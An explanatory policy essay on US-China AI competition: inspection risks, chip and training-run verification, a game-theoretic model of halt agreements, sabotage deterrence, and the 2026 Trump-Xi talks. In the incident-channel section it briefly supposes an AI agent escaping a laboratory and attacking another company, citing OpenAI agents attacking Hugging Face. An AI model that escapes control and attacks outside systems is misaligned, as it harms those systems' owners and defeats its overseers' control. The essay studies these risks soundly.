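Armies use AI to recognise objects in drone footage, sort intelligence and assess threats, sometimes much faster than people can, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that the Chinese army wants AI to speed up its decisions so it can act before its opponents. On 30 September the American Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous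 Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones, according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026).

AI also matters for hacking and for defence against it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argues that people are using Chinese models in cyberattacks and that America's best defence is to keep its laboratories ahead (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

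Faster decisions and better hacking would give a country an edge, but President Trump expects more. "Whoever wins SI wins", he said in November, using his administration's abbreviation for superintelligence, its name for all AI. To be that decisive, a lead would probably have to overcome nuclear deterrence. A far more capable AI might, for example, find the submarines that carry a rival's missiles, or disable the networks that control them.

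There are good reasons to doubt that a short lead would be enough. Nobody can rehearse such an attack on the real target, and a single surviving submarine could destroy many cities. Armies also take years to buy sensors and drones and learn to use them, so a country six months ahead in software might lose its lead before it had the equipment to exploit it. But these reasons don't rule out a successful attack, and a government that thought there was even a 5% chance of losing its deterrent would want to keep up.

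### Why inspections can be dangerous

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that fear of cheating cannot be the only reason rivals seldom agree to limit their weapons. The world spent $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, and rivals could save much of that if they agreed to keep the same balance of power with fewer weapons. If fear of cheating were the only obstacle, each side could let in enough inspectors to reassure the other.

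Their explanation is that inspectors learn too much. An inspector who checks that a base holds no banned missiles also sees how the base is guarded and what else is there, which would help the inspector's government attack it. A workable deal must therefore reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting country would rather use the information to attack than keep the deal.

An invented example shows how this can rule out every possible deal. Suppose compliance is worth 10 more to a country than an arms race, undetected cheating is worth 30 more, and a country caught cheating is back in the arms race. If *p* is the chance of being caught, cheating is worth (1 − *p*) × 30 on average, which is more than 10 unless *p* is at least two thirds. Suppose inspectors must visit 20 bases to have a two-thirds chance of catching a cheat, but after 15 visits their government would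 know enough to attack successfully. Then no number of visits can deter cheating without exposing the inspected country to attack.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, however, the two sides could always reach a deal if inspections revealed only whether a country was complying, even if the weapon would be quick to build and decisive. With perfect monitoring, a country would see its rival start to cheat and could respond just as it would have without a deal, so it would lose nothing by trying one. A large military prize therefore does not by itself make an agreement on AI impossible. An agreement depends on whether inspectors could check compliance without learning other secrets.

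In their historical cases, some leaders feared that rivals would exploit what inspectors learned. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, because Saddam Hussein believed that the United States would use what they learned to overthrow him. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might expose its military weaknesses, while France would not trust limits on Germany without them. The great powers did manage to limit large warships, which spies could count. During the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each superpower could monitor from outside.

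The arms races in these cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That makes the problem important, but it is unclear how much of the spending better inspections would have prevented, since the rivals also disagreed about other things. Timing may matter too. In a later book, Vaynman argues that political upheaval at home, such as a change of leader, can make rivals more willing to reach an agreement.

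How dangerous inspections are depends on how many places inspectors must enter, how much the banned activity resembles permitted ones, and what other secrets are kept nearby. Inspectors of frontier AI would need to enter relatively few places, because training happens at large sites that mostly belong to companies. But banned training would be hard to tell apart from permitted work, because the same chips can run a chatbot for customers one day and train a banned model the next. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception* that states do not want to give up valuable civilian uses to limit military ones.

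How much inspections would reveal depends on the site. A commercial data centre holds model weights and trade secrets, while a military one may also hold war plans. Inspectors would also learn where the power and cooling systems are, which could help a saboteur. By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, inspections should be riskier for China than for the United States, because a government that conceals more has more to lose from letting foreigners in.

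### How each side could check the other

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) divides the task of enforcing a limit on training into two parts. Inspectors first have to find the chips, then make sure nobody is using them for a banned run.

For the first part, each country would declare its chips, and inspectors would count them and install cameras to check that they stayed in place. Governments could start this immediately. Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips from the factory rather than relying on a search for secret data centres, partly because many small sites might be able to carry out one training run together.

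Chips could also report their own location. A chip would exchange signals with servers in known places, and since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply would prove that the chip was nearby. Inspectors would not have to enter the building. But each chip would sign its replies with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the replies.

A data centre could log what its chips did to show that too little time was left over for a banned run. This would be hard because the log would have to be nearly complete. At the speeds in the draft halt agreement, 10,000 H100s could reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations in 28 hours, or 280,000 chip-hours. The same chips have 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. A log that covered 96% of that time would leave 288,000 chip-hours unaccounted for, just enough for one banned run.

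Inspectors could check a log of the chips' work by repeating some of it and comparing the results, but they would need a data centre that both countries trusted with each other's secrets. A simpler method is to restrict the connections between chips, for example by giving groups of 128 chips fast connections within the group and slow ones to everything else. The slow connections could still carry text answers, but they would be too slow for the group to take part efficiently in a large training run. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing anyone's code.

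None of this would reveal chips that a country had failed to declare, though spies and satellites might. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared satellite pictures of data centres in Tennessee and the United Arab Emirates with their owners' announcements and found inconsistencies. Such pictures can therefore expose false claims about construction, but they cannot show what the chips inside are doing. Employees can reveal this, and Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work well for checking many kinds of claim. These methods would probably work less well in a secret laboratory whose staff risked prison for talking.

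| Method | What it can show | Is it ready? | What the inspected country must allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Building work and activity at large sites | Yes | Nothing |
| Counting chips and installing cameras | Declared chips are still there | Yes | Entry to data centres |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Hidden projects and false records | Yes | Contact with staff, who must feel safe to talk |
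| Slow connections between groups of chips | The chips cannot easily join a large training run | Needs minor changes to existing equipment | Entry, but no access to code |
| Chips that report their location | Roughly where each chip is | Needs chips that resist tampering | Signals from the chips |
| Logs, checked by repeating some of the work | What the chips did | Needs a data centre both sides trust | Use of code and data in that data centre |
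| Secure processors attached to chips | Whether the work matches the log | Under two years to design and test one version | A device on every chip |

Scher and Thiergart concluded in 2024 that countries could probably verify many kinds of AI agreement even at short notice, if they had the political will to admit inspectors. But most of the methods they examined still needed years of research. Coe and Vaynman's argument makes this a problem, because the methods that would reveal least about a country's other secrets are mostly unfinished. So a halt agreed soon would depend heavily on foreign inspectors entering data centres.

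### An agreement with a clock

Even good inspections are of little use if a country learns about cheating too late to respond. In the working paper *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) calculates how long a country would have. His example is Plan A from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and start again in 2040. *AI 2040* recommends this plan but does not predict that it will happen. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as basically an arms control deal.

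Gan assumes that the follower is six months behind and makes progress both through its own research and by learning from the leader. If the leader halts, the follower has less and less left to learn from it, so it slows down as it gets closer. In a simplified version of the model, suppose the follower was getting *u* times as much progress from the leader's work as from its own. It then catches up in

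6 months × (1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*) ÷ *u*.

If *u* is 3.9, the answer is 12 months. Gan took that figure from the AI Futures Project as an input and worked backwards to calculate how much the follower must be learning from the leader, which in his full model is 81% of its initial progress.

Suppose that both countries halt but the follower later restarts in secret. Gan assumes that each country's compute keeps doubling every six months during the halt, so the follower would have the same gap to close but more chips. A secret programme that began in month 24 would have 16 times as much compute as one that began on the first day. Gan also assumes that research speed grows with the square root of compute, so the follower's own research would start four times as fast. It would catch up in 5.74 months instead of 12.

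A shorter catch-up time makes cheating harder to deter. Gan gives each country these invented payoffs:

- 2.5 if both keep the agreement
- 3.2 if it cheats and the other side does not find out in time
- 1.0 if both race, which is also what happens if one side catches the other in time and restarts its own programme
- 0.6 if it waits while the other side advances

If *p* is the chance of being caught in time, a country that cheats can expect a payoff of 3.2 − 2.2*p*. This is no better than honesty when *p* is at least 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or about 32%. Inspectors can reach 32% with fairly light monitoring if they have a year, but they need heavier monitoring if they have only six months. Neither country will pay more for monitoring than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing.

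| Month of the halt | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Discoveries per month needed to deter cheating | Cost of monitoring to each country | Worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 1.80 | No |

The cost of enough monitoring reaches 1.5 in month 18.9, when the catch-up time has fallen to 6.89 months. After that, each country would rather race than pay for it. If monitoring cost half as much, a catch-up time of 3.45 months would be enough, and cooperation could last until month 31.8 of the planned 36. By then the halt would be due to end before a cheat could catch up. If monitoring cost twice as much, the catch-up time would need to be 13.79 months, but it is only 12 months on the first day, so the agreement could never start.

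The countries could also agree to do the same amount of safety research and let inspectors confirm it. Gan estimates that this would cut the risk of catastrophe during a 36-month halt by about a third. Cooperation would then be worth slightly more, so cheating would be less tempting and both sides would pay more for monitoring. This would extend the agreement to month 25.5.

If the leader needed two months to restart its programme after discovering cheating, cooperation would end sooner, at month 10.9. A follower still six months behind but with as many chips as the leader would also catch up sooner, in 4.4 months. In that case, the agreement could not start at the original monitoring cost, but it could at half that cost.

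### The assumptions behind month 18.9

The exact date means very little, because Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs as illustrations. It changes a great deal if the game uses the risks from his model of AI development, in which a race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. The leader would then rather let a cheater win than restart the race, so its threat to respond would not be believable. Safety research would eventually make the threat believable, but cooperation could last only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In a milder version, where a race carries a 28% risk of catastrophe, cooperation is worth less and ends almost immediately.

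The result also depends on Gan's assumption that a follower gains a decisive advantage by overtaking the halted leader, even briefly. In his simulation, a leader that did nothing until the halt expired after 36 months would still reach the most advanced stage first, in month 39.6. If only the final lead mattered, the follower would have little reason to cheat.

A third assumption is that the supply of chips keeps growing, but governments could change that. The worldwide freeze on chip production that Barnett and colleagues considered would largely stop the clock, unless either side found much better training methods. A freeze that rivals could verify from outside would also expose few military secrets. But the draft halt agreement lets countries keep adding chips as long as inspectors track them, so Gan's problem would apply to it.

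In the model, every violation that inspectors report is real, and both governments accept the finding. Real inspectors might raise a false alarm, and a government might restart its programme in response. The model also counts only the resources spent on monitoring and leaves out the military secrets that monitoring reveals, which are Coe and Vaynman's main concern. Including those secrets would make agreement harder.

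Deterring a rational cheat is also a low standard, because at the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that to 10% at the start of the halt would require monitoring that costs each country about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the agreement. A government that feared an irrational or badly informed rival would probably want that much protection.

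The model also starts the halt when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, which is earlier than Plan A would pause, so its dates do not apply directly to Plan A. Its general warning still applies, because if both countries kept adding chips during a five-year pause, they would have less and less time to respond to cheating, and inspections that were good enough in the first year might be inadequate by the fourth.

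### Threatening sabotage instead

States that cannot trust one another to halt might instead deter one another by threatening sabotage. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that a state racing for superintelligence threatens its rivals whether it succeeds and dominates them or fails and loses control of the AI. The rivals therefore have a reason to sabotage the project, first by covert hacking and, if that fails, by attacking its data centres. A state that expects sabotage should have little reason to race. The three think this form of deterrence already exists, and they want governments to make it more stable by stating clearly how they would respond and by building data centres far from cities.

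This would act directly on the incentive to race without requiring a treaty, though it could also support one. In Gan's model, a country that discovers cheating can only restart its own programme. A country that could also disable the cheating country's data centre might need less warning.

Critics doubt that the threat would work as nuclear deterrence does. *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), by RAND analysts Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, questions the comparison. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an unmistakable attack, whereas a state trying to stop a rival's AI project would have to strike first, against a project that advances gradually and might be harmless. Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), stresses that a state could easily misjudge a rival's progress and either miss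 a dangerous project or attack an ordinary one.

Striking first is also risky, which encourages delay. The more dangerous the sabotage, the more confident a state needs to be that its rival would otherwise succeed. Suppose, for illustration, that a rival's success would do a state 100 units of harm, and that sabotage would certainly work but carry a 20% chance of starting a war that did 400 units. Sabotage would then do 80 units of harm on average, so the state would act only if it thought the rival was more than 80% likely to succeed. By the time it was that confident, the rival might have finished the model and copied the weights elsewhere.

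Deterrence does not need certainty, since a government might hold back for fear that its rival could overreact. Covert hacking also carries less risk of war than a missile strike. But a state that fears sabotage will hide its data centres, bury them or spread them out, which makes them harder to inspect. Threats of sabotage and an agreement to halt can undermine each other, because inspectors need to know where the chips are and a country that expects an attack has a strong reason to keep that secret.

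Wang has since become Meta's chief AI officer. According to VOA, he wrote in an essay on 22 November 2026 that it was hard to imagine people staying in control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026 the U.S. and Chinese governments agreed to hold regular talks about AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are almost identical except that the U.S. version uses "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese version uses "AI". Before the next meeting, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

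Each government decides what to report through an incident channel, so the channel exposes few secrets but cannot show that a country has stopped doing something. It could still prevent a dangerous mistake. If an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory and attacked a Chinese company, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a quick explanation might persuade Beijing that the attack was an accident.

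Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. No written statement from the talks includes this agreement, VOA reports. The Chinese news agency Xinhua said only that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). China's foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems.

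The understanding goes further than the one Xi reached with President Biden in November 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained what counts as a major operation or how anyone would monitor compliance. It is unclear whether a commander would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole.

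A rule that a person must make the final decision to use a weapon would be extremely difficult to monitor. Inspectors would have to examine the software that commands an army's weapons, and few secrets are more valuable to an enemy. The army could also add or remove the human step by changing that software. By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, this rule is one of the least likely to get inspections. A limit on large training runs would be easier to check because much of the evidence is in commercial data centres.

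Neither government has committed to slowing AI development, and *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that their dialogue includes no such promise. Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that America "must stay ahead". Frudd reports that Trump said he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules, but he would not accept rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". The talks have therefore dealt with accidents and military use, where both countries can cooperate without giving up the race.

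Some people in Washington say that America could slow down if it were further ahead. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked several of them how far ahead would be enough, and none had a clear answer. She argues that the fear of losing to China is largely psychological, since Chinese models have stayed months behind while Americans keep finding new reasons to worry, such as China's larger electricity supply. That supply does not make up for China's shortage of advanced chips. She warns that unless people agree on how large a lead is enough, calls to get further ahead first can block limits on the speed of AI development indefinitely.

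A larger American lead could also make China less willing to agree. In Gan's example, slowing the follower's own research by a quarter lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5, which gives the leader more time to respond to cheating. But if the leader also expects to end up with 55% of the control after a race instead of 50%, the follower gains less from cooperating and has more reason to cheat. With the catch-up times unchanged, this change in expected control makes cooperation end in month 10.8 instead of month 18.9.
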